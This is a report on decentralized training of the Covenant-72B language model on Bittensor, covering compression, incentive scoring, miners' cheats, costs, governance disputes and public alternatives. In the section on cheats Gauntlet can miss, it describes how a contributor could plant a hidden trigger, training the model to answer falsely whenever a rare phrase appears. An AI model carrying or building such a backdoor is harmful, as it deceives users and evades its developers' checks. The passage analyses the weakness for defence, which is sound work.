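At the better setting, SparseLoCo nearly matched ordinary training while sending about a nine-hundredth as much data. Choosing the largest values was very important, since sending a random 3.12% instead raised the error to 2.98. Rounding the values to two bits did no measurable harm, but rounding them to one bit ruined the model.

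Covenant-72B's workers sent 1.56% of their values. In tests with 16 workers, sending that share gave very slightly better results than DiLoCo when workers trained alone for 15 steps between exchanges (2.76 against 2.77, where lower is better) and worse results when they trained alone for 50 (2.92 against 2.87). Covenant-72B used 30 steps, so it is unclear which method would have produced the better model. But DiLoCo's uploads would have been more than 36 times as large, even at eight bits per value.

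Training with more workers also produced a worse model from the same amount of text. With 50 steps between exchanges, SparseLoCo's best error rose from 2.78 with eight workers to 2.88 with 32, while ordinary training stayed at 2.69. A network with thousands of contributors will need a method that loses less accuracy as workers are added.

Training a model across separate facilities doesn't require a token or the participation of strangers. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) reported using a newer version of DiLoCo to train across separate facilities more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. Subnet 3 added a way to accept and pay for contributions from people nobody had vetted.

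### Paying for improvement

Gensyn's Verde requires a second trainer to reproduce the first one's work exactly. Gauntlet only asks whether a contribution made the model better, so participants can use whatever hardware and training tricks they like. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe how a validator measures the improvement:

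loss score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − sΔ, D)

L is the model's error on a small batch of text, D. Δ is the participant's contribution, and s is a small step size. If the error is 2.500 before the validator applies the contribution and 2.497 after, the score is 0.003. A contribution that raises the error gets a negative score. Scoring takes far less computing than repeating the training because the validator runs the model on only a little text.

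A participant's scores vary from round to round even when the participant changes nothing, and the validator has time to test only a few participants each round. It therefore treats each set of tests as a match, ranks the participants in it and updates a skill rating for each, similar to a chess rating. In simulations, a participant who trained on twice as much text soon rose above the default participant, and one whose model was three steps out of date fell behind.

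Loss scores alone can't catch a copier. Uploads are public, so a lazy participant can download someone else's good contribution and submit it before the deadline. To expose this, the validator assigns each participant some text every round, and checks whether the contribution reduces the error on that text more than on text picked at random. Honest training usually helps most with the text it used. A copied contribution has no particular connection with the copier's own text. The validator keeps a running record, m, for each participant:

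new m = γm + (1 − γ) × (+1 if the assigned text improved more, −1 if it improved less)

The constant γ sets how slowly the record changes. Over time, m becomes positive for an honest participant and stays near zero for a copier. The final score is m multiplied by the skill rating, so a copier's score stays near zero even if their skill rating is excellent.

Gauntlet also runs quick checks on a larger group of participants to confirm that each upload arrived on time, has the right format and came from an up-to-date model. To show that their model is up to date, participants send two values from every grid of parameters, which the validator compares with its own. In the original design, each failure multiplied m by 0.75, so five in a row cut a participant's score by about three quarters.

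The validator sets pay by subtracting the lowest score from everyone's and squaring the results, so a participant with twice the margin over the lowest scorer earns four times as much. This is meant to encourage people with ten graphics cards to use all ten for one strong contribution instead of registering ten weak ones. Bittensor then combines the validators' scores through Yuma Consensus, as it does on other subnets.

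### The first run and its attackers

Jacob Steeves built the first version of the system, according to TAO Daily's *Const and Sam Dare Discusses Covenant-72B Launch at Covenant AI’s TGIF*, and the team soon found that miners behaved unpredictably. Learn Bittensor's *τemplar* describes three ways miners exploited the system or could have.

The most damaging attack came on Christmas Day 2024, when someone discovered that a pseudo-gradient with enormous values could disrupt the whole subnet, because a single huge number dominates an average. The developers worked for 48 hours to fix the problem. Gauntlet now scales contributions before averaging them, so that no participant has much more influence on the result than the others.

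Some miners did good work until they had a high rating, then switched off their machines and kept earning from that rating. The quick checks shorten the time they can earn this way. The third cheat was copying, which the assigned text is meant to detect.

A small amount of bad work does more harm to training than to an ordinary blockchain. According to Learn Bittensor, training can tolerate only 5% to 7.5% bad work, or about one contributor in a group of 15.

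The first full test of Gauntlet was training a model with 1.2 billion parameters, which Lidin and colleagues described in May 2025. The run still used DeMo. It lasted 20,000 rounds of 84 seconds, or just over 19 days, and used about 200 graphics cards. In each round, the 15 best-rated contributions went into the model.

The resulting model performed about as well as one the researchers trained in the ordinary way for the same number of steps. Both scored 51.0% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to passages. The network's model scored 0.5 points lower on a second test and 0.3 points higher on a third. The ordinary model trained on 120 billion text tokens. Nobody could count precisely how many the network's miners used, but it was between 100 and 200 billion, so the network may have needed considerably more text to get similar results.

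### Cheats that Gauntlet can still miss

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a participant can still do harm that the scoring doesn't detect, and that a single bad contribution can enter the model before the sender's score falls. Scaling limits the damage from such a contribution.

A participant could sabotage the model by training it to give false answers whenever a rare phrase appears, while doing useful work on everything else. The model's error on ordinary web text would still go down, so the participant would still be paid. There is no sign that anyone has done this, but there is little reason to expect that the scoring would catch it.

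A Sybil attack also looks possible. An operator could register under two names, train once on the text assigned to both, and submit nearly the same result under each. Both submissions could pass the text test, because it measures only whether the model improved more on the assigned text than on random text. If the operator trained on only one name's assignment and uploaded that file twice, it should fail under the other name. Squaring the scores wouldn't discourage the attack, since both submissions would be strong contributions. The published simulations don't cover this attack.

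Nor can Gauntlet detect a dishonest validator, because it is the validator that does the measuring.

### Six thousand rounds

Training Covenant-72B took about 6,190 rounds. Each had a 20-minute window for computing and then an average of 70 seconds for communication, so the graphics cards were computing about 94.5% of the time. At that pace, the whole run would take 91 days without interruptions. INTELLECT-1, an earlier model trained over the internet by approved participants, had less than a seventh as many parameters, but its training took 8.3 minutes of communication for every 38 minutes of computing.

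At most 20 participants could contribute to a round. On average, 24.4 were active and the validator used the work of 16.9. The other seven or eight did work that never reached the model. Since about three places were still free, the checks must have rejected many of these participants. Some were probably honest, because Templar's *Checkpoint-One*, a progress report from early in the run, mentions miners who fell out of sync or missed the deadline.

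At least 70 identities contributed over the whole run. The number of participants could be higher, because an identity on Bittensor can change hands, or lower, because one operator can hold several identities. Lidin and colleagues cite the first reason to call the count a lower bound on participants, but the second means that isn't quite right.

The figure of 1.1 trillion text tokens is also an estimate. Participants sent only pseudo-gradients, so Templar multiplied the number of miners by the number of tokens each was supposed to process, then subtracted an amount for failed uploads. When miners found ways to work faster, the team shortened the time allowed.

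The team also had to adjust the training during the run. After about 80,000 steps, there were fewer participants than planned, so the team extended the schedule by holding the learning rate (which controls the size of each local step) constant for 13,500 steps. After about 110,000 steps, the model stopped improving much, and cutting α from 1 to 0.65 helped.

### How fast were the connections?

The 70 seconds are hard to reconcile with the connection speeds in the same report. Lidin and colleagues give the limits as 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. At those speeds, uploading two gigabytes would take 145 seconds, and downloading the contributions of 19 other participants would take another ten minutes. A round would last more than 32 minutes, and the cards would be idle for over a third of it.

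The numbers fit much better if the speeds were in megabytes, which are eight times as large. The 12 seconds that the team reported for an earlier model with eight billion parameters also fits better, assuming similar compression. If so, participants had connections of around four gigabits per second, which are normal in data centres but rare in homes. Training at the slower speeds would still have been possible, but it would have taken about 50% longer.

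### How good was the model?

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two models of similar size that were trained in ordinary data centres. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, from 2023, was trained on 2 trillion tokens of text. LLM360 K2 has 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The scores are the percentage of questions each model answered correctly with no worked examples in the prompt.

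| Test | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing sensible endings) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
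| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of the seven tests and LLaMA-2-70B on two. This is a strong result for a model trained on less text by a changing group of strangers. INTELLECT-1 scored only 32.7 on MMLU, where guessing gives about 25.

Covenant-72B was behind both of the other models on MMLU until the last 90 rounds of training, when the team switched from general web text to a mixture that included instructions, code and mathematics. This mixture was only 1.3% of the training text, but it raised the MMLU score from 62.5 to 67.1, which put the model ahead. The gain is not evidence for or against training over the internet, since a data centre could have made the same switch.

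A fairer test of the method is to compare the models partway through training, after the same amount of text. The Hugging Face page for Covenant-72B compares them at 420 billion tokens. At that point, Covenant-72B was well ahead of K2 on ARC-Challenge (53.8 against 45.7) and slightly behind on HellaSwag (77.1 against 78.2) and MMLU (47.5 against 50.0). The two models used different training data, so this is not a controlled experiment either, but there is no sign that distributed training made the model much worse.

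The differences were bigger after Covenant AI tuned the model to hold conversations:

| Test | Covenant-72B-Chat | K2-Chat | LLaMA-2-70B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) | 63.9 | 79.0 | 52.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 26.3 | 19.1 | 10.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.7 | 45.5 | 40.7 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 55.0 | 69.8 | 63.2 |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 39.7 | 46.6 | 48.7 |
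| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 40.9 | 45.4 | 35.2 |

The model followed instructions much better than K2 but was much worse at school arithmetic and general reasoning. On MuSR it was slightly behind even the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, which scored 40.2.

All these comparisons are with old models. Clark (2026) wrote in the AI research newsletter *ImportAI 449* that Covenant-72B was basically a standard model that would have pleased people in 2023 or 2024 but was "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

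### What "permissionless" meant in practice

Lidin and colleagues describe the run as permissionless, which is true in the narrow sense that participants did not have to apply or be on an approved list. New participants could also replace those who left. This openness distinguished the run from earlier ones of its kind.

The hardware requirement still kept almost everyone out. To be competitive, a participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre cards or the equivalent. SparseLoCo reduces what participants send, but each still has to hold the entire model, along with a correction and two running averages for every parameter. At 32 bits per number, that takes more than a terabyte, while a top gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory. The designers' workstations and gamers' PCs that token networks promised to put to use could not have joined this run.

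Twenty participants with eight cards each supplied 160 cards in total, which was enough for this model but far fewer than leading AI companies use. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* concludes that training the largest models this way is technically feasible, but that those attempting it are unlikely to gather enough computing power this decade.

Participants also depended on one company, the cloud provider Cloudflare, to exchange their pseudo-gradients. They stored the files there and published the access keys on the blockchain. This meant that nobody had to configure a home firewall and every file carried a reliable timestamp. But if Cloudflare had gone down or closed the accounts, training would have stopped.

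Control over the model was just as concentrated. Several validators could influence pay through Yuma Consensus, but in Gauntlet's original design, the validator with the most stake chose which contributions went into the model. It also kept the official copy that newcomers started from. Gauntlet's designers wrote in 2025 that later versions could decentralize both jobs. Templar reported that the validator with the most stake also kept the official copy in the 72-billion-parameter run, and that it sometimes ran out of memory, which could leave other participants with the wrong version.

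Covenant AI chose the model's design, its training text and the changes to its learning rate, and the participants had no say in these decisions. The company also tuned the model for conversation offline, on another 14.8 billion text tokens, so the chat model's scores are only partly the result of the network's work. Another Bittensor subnet, Gradients, separately tuned the model, according to TAO Daily's *Templar and Gradients Deliver Covenant72B Production-Ready DeAI Model*. Covenant AI released its own versions under an open licence, along with copies from earlier stages of the training, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model or train it further without asking the company or joining Bittensor.

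## What the 72-billion-parameter model was worth and who controlled the network

Lidin and colleagues describe in detail the computing used to train Covenant-72B. They don't give its price, but their figures are good enough to estimate it.

Training a model of this kind takes about six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per parameter for every text token. For Covenant-72B, the total was

6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

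In one round, a contributor processed 192 passages of 2,048 text tokens at each of 30 steps, for a total of 11.8 million text tokens. That takes 5.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. To finish in 20 minutes, the contributor's eight B200 cards had to average a combined rate of about 4.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

At 11.8 million tokens per contribution, 1.1 trillion text tokens required about 93,000 contributions. Each contribution occupied eight cards for 21 minutes, including communication time, so together they used 263,000 card-hours. With an average of 16.9 contributors per round, this would have taken about 81 days.

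The real total was probably higher. The run took about 6,190 rounds, or 91 days. The difference may come from failed uploads, which the text-token count leaves out. An average of 24.4 participants were also active in each round, and those whose work the validator rejected still had to pay for their GPUs.

| What the estimate counts | Card-hours | Cost at $3 an hour | Cost at $5 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
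| Only the text in the official total | 263,000 | $0.8 million | $1.3 million |
| All rounds, accepted contributors | 295,000 | $0.9 million | $1.5 million |
| All rounds, everyone active | 426,000 | $1.3 million | $2.1 million |

The hourly prices are assumptions, because the rent for a B200 depends on the supplier and contract length. The table also leaves out salaries, the validator's own computing, earlier test runs and the tuning for conversation.

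### What token holders paid

Miners had to recover these costs by selling subnet tokens. If they only broke even and received the usual 41% of the subnet's emission, the whole emission was worth about $2 million to $5 million. This is plausible. Bittensor issued about 980,000 TAO between the start of the run and the model's release in March 2026. At that spring's prices of $180 to $340, each 1% of that TAO was worth $1.8 million to $3.3 million, and an equal split would have given each of the 128 subnets 0.8%. Subnet 3 was among the best known, so it may have received more, in which case token holders paid more than the estimate.

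Splitting training among separate machines also wastes some of the computing. Epoch AI cites research on DiLoCo in which splitting a run among eight machines reduced the model's quality as much as cutting the computing by a factor of 1.5. Extending that rule to 17 contributors gives a factor of about 1.7. At that rate, one data centre could have produced an equally good model in roughly 150,000 card-hours, for $450,000 to $760,000. The rule may not hold exactly for SparseLoCo, but on these assumptions token holders paid at least four times what computing for an ordinary run would have cost.

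### Publicity and practical use

Evidence that anyone came to depend on the model is hard to find. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* describes the praise it received and the rise in token prices, but mentions no customers or products. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, compared Bittensor's approach to "a modern version of folding@home". AI tokens as a group rose more than 40% in a day, and the model contributed to a 90% rally in TAO.

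That rally was worth far more than the computing. About 10.8 million TAO existed at the time, so a rise from $180 to $340 added roughly $1.7 billion to their market value on paper. The model did not cause all of the rise, and much of the gain later disappeared. Still, the publicity from Covenant-72B was probably worth more to TAO holders than the language model itself was to anyone.

The chat version was tuned on conversations of at most 8,192 text tokens, or about 6,000 English words, which is too short for a long report or a large program. The tuning also left out examples of models reasoning at length before they answer.

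Lidin and colleagues did not compare Covenant-72B with any conventionally trained model from 2025 or 2026, but the amount of training gives some idea of how it would have compared. DeepSeek-V3, a free model from late 2024, trained on 14.8 trillion text tokens, more than 13 times as many as Covenant-72B. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 Opus each took around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about 40 times as much as Covenant-72B. Better methods can make up for part of such a difference, but Covenant-72B used a standard design and scored close to a model from 2023. A developer choosing a free model in 2026 had little reason to pick it, except to study how the network had trained it.

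### Better algorithms or token rewards?

Two earlier training runs over the internet, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 and Nous Research's Consilience 40B, accepted only approved contributors. The results given here for Consilience 40B come from its first run.

| Model | Participants | Parameters | Text tokens | FLOP | ARC-Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Approved | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 44.8 | 32.7 |
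| Consilience 40B | Approved | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 31.1 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | Open | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 56.8 | 67.1 |

Covenant-72B was clearly the best of the three. Consilience was trained with almost five times as much computing as INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on all seven tests that Lidin and colleagues ran, so neither approving participants nor a larger training run guaranteed a good result. The three models also used different training text, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of letting strangers take part.

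Better compression explains most of the increase in size from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B, which is seven times as large. INTELLECT-1's participants sent every value in their updates. If transfers took up most of Covenant-72B's 70 seconds between rounds, sending every value would have lengthened the transfers to about 40 minutes for every 20 minutes of computing. Epoch AI calculated that stronger compression should allow a model eight times as large as INTELLECT-1.

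The token's contribution is harder to measure. INTELLECT-1 used up to 112 of Nvidia's H100 cards, while Covenant-72B had places for 160 of the newer B200s. The rewards therefore brought in more computing power than INTELLECT-1 had with approved contributors, though not a large number of participants. They also kept replacement contributors available, which mattered in a run that lasted months. Pluralis Research instead trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model through a volunteer network, using a method that splits a model among machines so that people can contribute home graphics cards.

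More machines can join when the work divides easily. For INTELLECT-2, more than 800 machines generated practice answers for an existing 32-billion-parameter model, and a smaller group used those answers to train it. Generating the answers took four times as much computing as the training. Prime Intellect then ran the larger INTELLECT-3 project in a centralized setting.

Subnet 3 also had a wealthy backer. According to TAO Daily, Fish, who owns the subnet Lium, said that Steeves had given Templar to Covenant AI's founder for free, found developers and donated start-up money. Steeves was also one of the largest holders of Templar's token. His purchases would have supported its price and therefore its emission, so the funding partly reflected one co-founder's judgement rather than a broad market's.

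### Epoch AI's forecast

In December 2025, Epoch AI forecast that internet training was unlikely to catch up with the leading models this decade. The largest completed internet runs had used about 1,000 times less computing than models such as xAI's Grok 4, and Covenant-72B is in the same range as those runs. Internet training had grown 600,000-fold in scale since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold a year for the leading models. If both rates continued, internet training would catch up in five and a half years.

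Epoch AI doubts that these growth rates will continue, because the networks depend on people to supply machines. Folding@home's peak of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, sustained for 100 days, would train a model on the scale of GPT-4. Bitcoin's equipment is worth about $30 billion, enough to pay for a gigawatt AI data centre. From these examples, Epoch AI estimates that the largest training networks could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold, and that rapid growth could last three to six years. But at the current pace of 20-fold a year, even 3,000-fold growth would take less than three years, so that pace may end sooner.

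The article's speed for subnet 3, 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, also seems too high. Twenty contributors working at the rate calculated above would reach 8.6 × 10¹⁶, about a tenth as much. At the higher speed, training Covenant-72B would have taken six days. The article doesn't include a calculation for the figure, but a misplaced power of ten would explain it. The estimate of 30-fold growth supports this explanation, because Folding@home's peak divided by 30 is about 8 × 10¹⁶.

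Epoch AI describes subnet 3 as about 300 times slower than a leading AI data centre, but at the lower speed it was about 3,500 times slower.

### Covenant AI leaves

On April 9, 2026, about a month after the model's release, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, called the network's claim that no single entity controls it "a lie". According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Dare accused Steeves of:

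- suspending emission to Covenant AI's three subnets
- taking away the company's power to moderate its own community channels
- declaring its infrastructure obsolete without consulting it
- selling large amounts of tokens during disputes, to put pressure on the company

Steeves denied this the next day. "I do not have the ability to suspend emissions," he wrote, in a statement reported in The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he had sold some of the three subnets' tokens because the subnets weren't running and were burning nearly all their miners' rewards. By his account, the sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams, though Fish put them at about 5% of Steeves's holdings. Steeves admitted that he had temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts that Steeves described as honest criticism. He did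 not answer the charge that he controlled the network's upgrades.

Both accounts of the emission could be true. Under the flow rule then in force, a large holder could cut off a subnet's emission by selling, without special access. It is unclear whether Steeves sold enough to do that.

Within hours of the announcement, Dare's wallets also sold subnet tokens for about 37,000 TAO, worth roughly $10 million, in two main transactions that TAO Daily found on the blockchain. That is almost five times the highest estimate of what the computing for Covenant-72B cost. The comparison is loose, because the tokens came from three subnets and Dare may have bought some of them or received them as gifts, but it suggests that owning a successful subnet could pay better than doing its work.

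The sale took TAO out of the pools where miners and investors would have sold their own tokens, though this doesn't disprove Dare's charges. The price of TAO fell from $338 to $285 in two hours and later to about $262. Reported declines range from 15% to 25%, depending on the period measured. TAO Daily estimates that Bittensor's subnet tokens lost a combined total of more than $300 million.

### Who held the keys

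Bittensor's documents support Dare's general complaint about central control better than the specific charge about emission. According to an April 2026 draft of Bittensor's documentation, the Opentensor Foundation had kept "careful operational control since its inception". Bittensor's *Governance* explains that three keys belonging to the foundation, known together as the Triumvirate, can change the network's software and override its ordinary rules. In 2024, Bittensor also gave these keys the power to put the whole chain into a "safe mode".

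A Senate made up of the largest validators was once supposed to check this power. Bittensor's *Governance* (2024) said that a majority of the Senate had to approve each proposal. By mid-2026 the developers had removed the Senate from the software, and the documentation stated, "There is no on-chain voting today." None of this establishes Dare's allegation that Steeves controlled the other keyholders.

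Before the dispute, developers had been discussing ways to cut off emission to a subnet. In February, ppolewicz (2026) proposed reducing a subnet's share of emission to zero if more than half the vote favored suppressing it, but it is unclear whether the network adopted the change.

Six weeks after saying that he could not suspend emission, Steeves announced that the network would start suspending it. His code proposal, *Restrict sudo_set_subnet_emission_enabled to root origin* (posted as unconst, 2026), took the emission switch away from subnet owners so that "only the Triumvirate" could use it. The published code in Bittensor's *set-subnet-emission-enabled* includes this restriction.

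Switching a subnet off stops new TAO from entering its pool. Miners, validators and the owner still receive subnet tokens, but these become harder to sell at a good price. According to Bittensor's *subnet_emission_enabled*, new subnets start with the switch off. If so, three keyholders decide whether a new subnet ever receives TAO, even though anyone can pay to open one.

Steeves chose and announced the targets himself, which fits Dare's description of how the network made decisions. But the switch came after the dispute, so it doesn't prove that he lied in April.

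### Taking a subnet from its owner

Covenant AI kept collecting the owner's 18% of emission after it left, because Bittensor had no procedure for replacing a subnet's owner. Steeves proposed a general rule instead of having the Triumvirate take the subnets back. TAO Daily's *Bittensor Community Presses Const on the Conviction Upgrade. Here Are His Answers* describes his plan, which would let people lock up a subnet's tokens to support whoever they wanted to run it. Dare had worked on a version of the idea at Opentensor, and Steeves called not introducing it sooner his "real error", according to index.vn.

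The software converts locked tokens into a score called conviction, which grows with time. A lock reaches about 63% of its full weight after 43 days and 86% after 86 days (Arbos, 2026, *The V431 Upgrade*). The current owner's locks count in full immediately. From July, once the total conviction in a subnet more than a year old passed 10% of its outstanding tokens, ownership went to whoever had the most conviction.

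Suppose a subnet has a million tokens and its owner locks 60,000. A challenger locks 70,000, which count for about 60,500 after 86 days. The challenger now has slightly more than the owner, and their combined total has passed the threshold of 100,000, so the challenger takes over. The tokens the owner locked in defence helped the challenger reach that threshold.

Bittensor's *Conviction Normalization* (2026) acknowledged this flaw. A new rule took effect on August 14, according to Taostats' *Runtime 447 (release v447)*, and a challenger must now reach 18% alone. In the example, someone who locked 200,000 tokens would need about 99 days.

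This protects investors from an owner who walks away, but it gives control of a subnet to whoever can lock up the most tokens for long enough. In April, Steeves said he would lock all his Templar tokens and pass the subnet to a team of its miners. He could therefore use his wealth to influence who replaced the company that had accused him of having too much control.

### After the split

Covenant AI said it would continue its research elsewhere and announce new projects soon. It does not appear to have released a larger model by December 2026.

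Joint training on Bittensor continued without it. In April, TAO Daily's *Everything Bittensor Shipped in 7 Days* reported that a project called Teutonic had finished training a model with 1 billion parameters and started one with 3.3 billion. In May, the headline of TAO Daily's *Bittensor This Week* announced a training run for a model with 176 billion parameters, though starting a run that large is much easier than completing it and getting a good model.

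Bittensor has been slower to share control. According to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*, Steeves promised in May that there would be a voting system by the summer and that the Opentensor Foundation would then dissolve itself. A June draft of Bittensor's *Governance* described voting as live from June 24. But Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), updated in August, said the system was not yet running on the mainnet.

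Under the plan, a group of up to 20 approved people could propose changes. The Triumvirate would vote on each one, and two of its three members could reject it. Proposals that passed would go to a second group of up to 32 voters, half of them leading subnet owners and half the largest stakeholders. A change would take effect within two days unless at least 51% of this group voted against it, which is 17 votes if every seat is full. The limit of one seat per person is applied per wallet, so someone rich enough to qualify with several wallets could hold several seats.

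This would make it harder for the Triumvirate to impose a change, but the Triumvirate could still block any change it disliked. Rao Foundation's *Runtime 452 (proposed)* shows that software upgrades still needed the Triumvirate's signature in August. In November, Bittensor's list of completed and upcoming upgrades did not include the voting system.

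## Tokens compared with other ways to fund public-interest AI

Public-interest AI is AI work that mainly benefits people who don't pay for it. Examples include a language model for Romansh, which about 60,000 people in Switzerland speak; safety research, including interpretability, the study of how a trained model arrives at its answers; and scientific tools. In November 2026 Google gave Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits to turn a weather model into a free tool for projecting the climate five to 50 years ahead (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*).

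Markets underfund public-interest AI because nobody can charge everyone who benefits. Suppose a Romansh model costs $1 million to build and would be worth $25 to each speaker, or $1.5 million in total. The model is worth building, but if anyone can download it for free, most speakers will wait for someone else to pay. A company could keep the model private and sell access, but it would have to collect two thirds of the total value to break even, and schools and researchers couldn't adapt the model. Safety research has the same problem. If a company publishes a way to detect deceptive outputs from a model, its competitors benefit without sharing the cost.

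### The case for tokens

A token network can raise large sums without persuading a minister, a foundation or a grant committee. At July 2026 prices, Bittensor's miners were earning about $151 million a year, roughly what the main US grant for Ai2's open models provides over five years ($152 million).

Alexander Long of Pluralis Research makes a fuller case in *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024), which describes models trained by a crowd as a public good with guaranteed access that would also use idle hardware. Volunteers alone could not supply enough computing power, since Folding@home's peak was less than a hundredth of what Meta planned to buy in 2024. But payment attracts far more machines. Long estimates that Bitcoin mining drew an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022, about 70 times what Meta's 350,000 new GPUs would use. Long accepts that a crowd's computing may cost more, but argues that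 this matters little if the crowd can train a better model, because more people will use it.

The argument for token networks that attracts the most attention is that nobody could switch them off. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers. Lawfare reported in October that access had returned on July 1. Fortune (2026) described the order as the first use of a feared "kill switch", which led European politicians to renew their calls for AI under their own countries' control. Crypto investors and builders saw the shutdown as proof that AI belongs on networks that no company or government can turn off, according to The Defiant's *Fable's Shutdown Hands Crypto Its Case for Decentralized AI*.

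These arguments have some force. A hospital or ministry that depends on one foreign company's model takes a real risk, and grant committees can be slow and conservative. The hardware argument is weaker, because Bitcoin's specialized machines can compute hashes but can't train models.

### What token holders get from a free model

Open weights, meaning model parameters that anyone can download, already protect against a model being withdrawn, because an organization that has downloaded them can keep running the model whatever happens to its developer. Galaxy (2026), a financial firm that may own some of the tokens it writes about, concedes that open weights "require no crypto at all". A token network mainly helps people who don't have the hardware to run a model themselves, but today's networks don't offer them a service that nobody can withdraw. One company operates Chutes, and three keyholders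 can cut off any Bittensor subnet's token emission.

If a network issues new tokens to pay for a free model, existing holders fund it through dilution but get only what everyone else gets. They can sell their tokens and still download the model. Taxpayers can't opt out this way, which is a large part of why governments can pay for things that markets don't.

Advocates promise both open weights and a service worth paying a network for, but each makes the other harder to achieve. The network could charge people to run the model. If the weights are open, though, a competitor can offer the same model for less, because it doesn't have to recover the cost of training. Pluralis has a design that avoids this problem by splitting a model so that no participant ever holds all of it. The network would then have something to sell, and Galaxy points out that nobody could alter or withdraw the model. But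 a school couldn't run the model on its own computers, and a researcher couldn't examine the whole of it.

Publicity is a more promising source of value. Covenant-72B helped raise the market value of TAO by far more than the model cost, so a free model can pay for itself as an advertisement. This works only while investors are impressed, and a 72-billion-parameter model praised by Nvidia's chief executive will impress more of them than an improvement in a model's Romansh grammar. AI tokens also rose after the June order, although their networks had produced nothing new that week. MetaTrader's *Is Decentralized AI About to Have a Moment?* warned that a 30% jump "is not a verdict on the technology".

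Some holders may accept the losses as a donation to a good cause. They could make the same donation without a token.

### Switzerland's Apertus

Apertus is a family of models from two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. They released the first two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, in September 2025. Both were trained on 15 trillion text tokens in more than 1,000 languages. Training the larger model took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 13 times as much as Covenant-72B.

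Apertus is publicly funded. EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* reports that the programme behind it started with more than 10 million hours of graphics card time, which would be worth about $20 million at $2 an hour. The ETH Board, which oversees EPFL and ETH Zurich, added 20 million Swiss francs for 2025 to 2028, according to its *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. Both sums also cover other projects.

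Apertus is unusually open. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists the weights, data, code, training recipes and a charter of the values that the models should follow as open. The team also honours website owners' requests not to use their text, even when those requests came after the text was collected. This puts Apertus at a disadvantage because competitors train on material that it leaves out.

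Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports more than four million downloads after a year, but the project's community lead knew of only about 70 outside deployments. These include the canton of Ticino, which uses Apertus to translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider, and a project in Singapore that has adapted it for South-East Asian languages. Other users were disappointed. The Zurich agency Liip tested Apertus for answering citizens' questions and had not used it for any client. An engineer at Artificialy, which likes the model, judged the first version about two years behind the best US models.

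A few institutions control the initiative, and outsiders have complained. Swiss universities told the Swiss Science Council (2026) that it seemed to serve ETH Zurich, EPFL and their sister institutes more than the country. Researchers can apply for computing time, but someone still has to choose which projects receive it. EPFL reports that the programme's third call for large projects awarded 8.5 million hours.

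### Ai2's Olmo

Ai2 publishes the weights, data, code and training logs of its Olmo models, as well as copies of the models saved during training. The US National Science Foundation says that it is contributing $75 million of the $152 million for Ai2's current project and that Nvidia is contributing the other $77 million. The project's own computers began operating in May 2026.

Olmo 3, from late 2025, gives the best available price for a public model. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report that the 32-billion-parameter version occupied 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 cards for about 56 days. That is 1.38 million card-hours, or $2.75 million at $2 an hour, and it includes restarts after crashes and the tuning that followed the main training. The estimated $2 million to $5 million that Covenant-72B cost token holders is in the same range. But Olmo's main training used about twice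 as much computing, and a version tuned for longer scored 96.2 on MATH, a set of competition problems on which Covenant-72B's chat version scored 26.3. (The test conditions differ, and much of the gap comes from training Olmo to reason at length before it answers.)

The $2.75 million leaves out salaries and most of the earlier experiments. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that exploratory work can account for 82% of a training effort. At that share, a final run costing $2.75 million would imply about $15 million of computing in total. A scheme that pays only for the finished model would have to pay enough to cover those experiments, or developers would have to fund them some other way.

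Nathan Lambert, who helped build Olmo, considers it influential even though it is "far from the frontier in performance". In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, he describes it as research infrastructure that lets other scientists study questions about training that Ai2 would never have time to answer. A network that paid for benchmark scores would not have rewarded most of that value.

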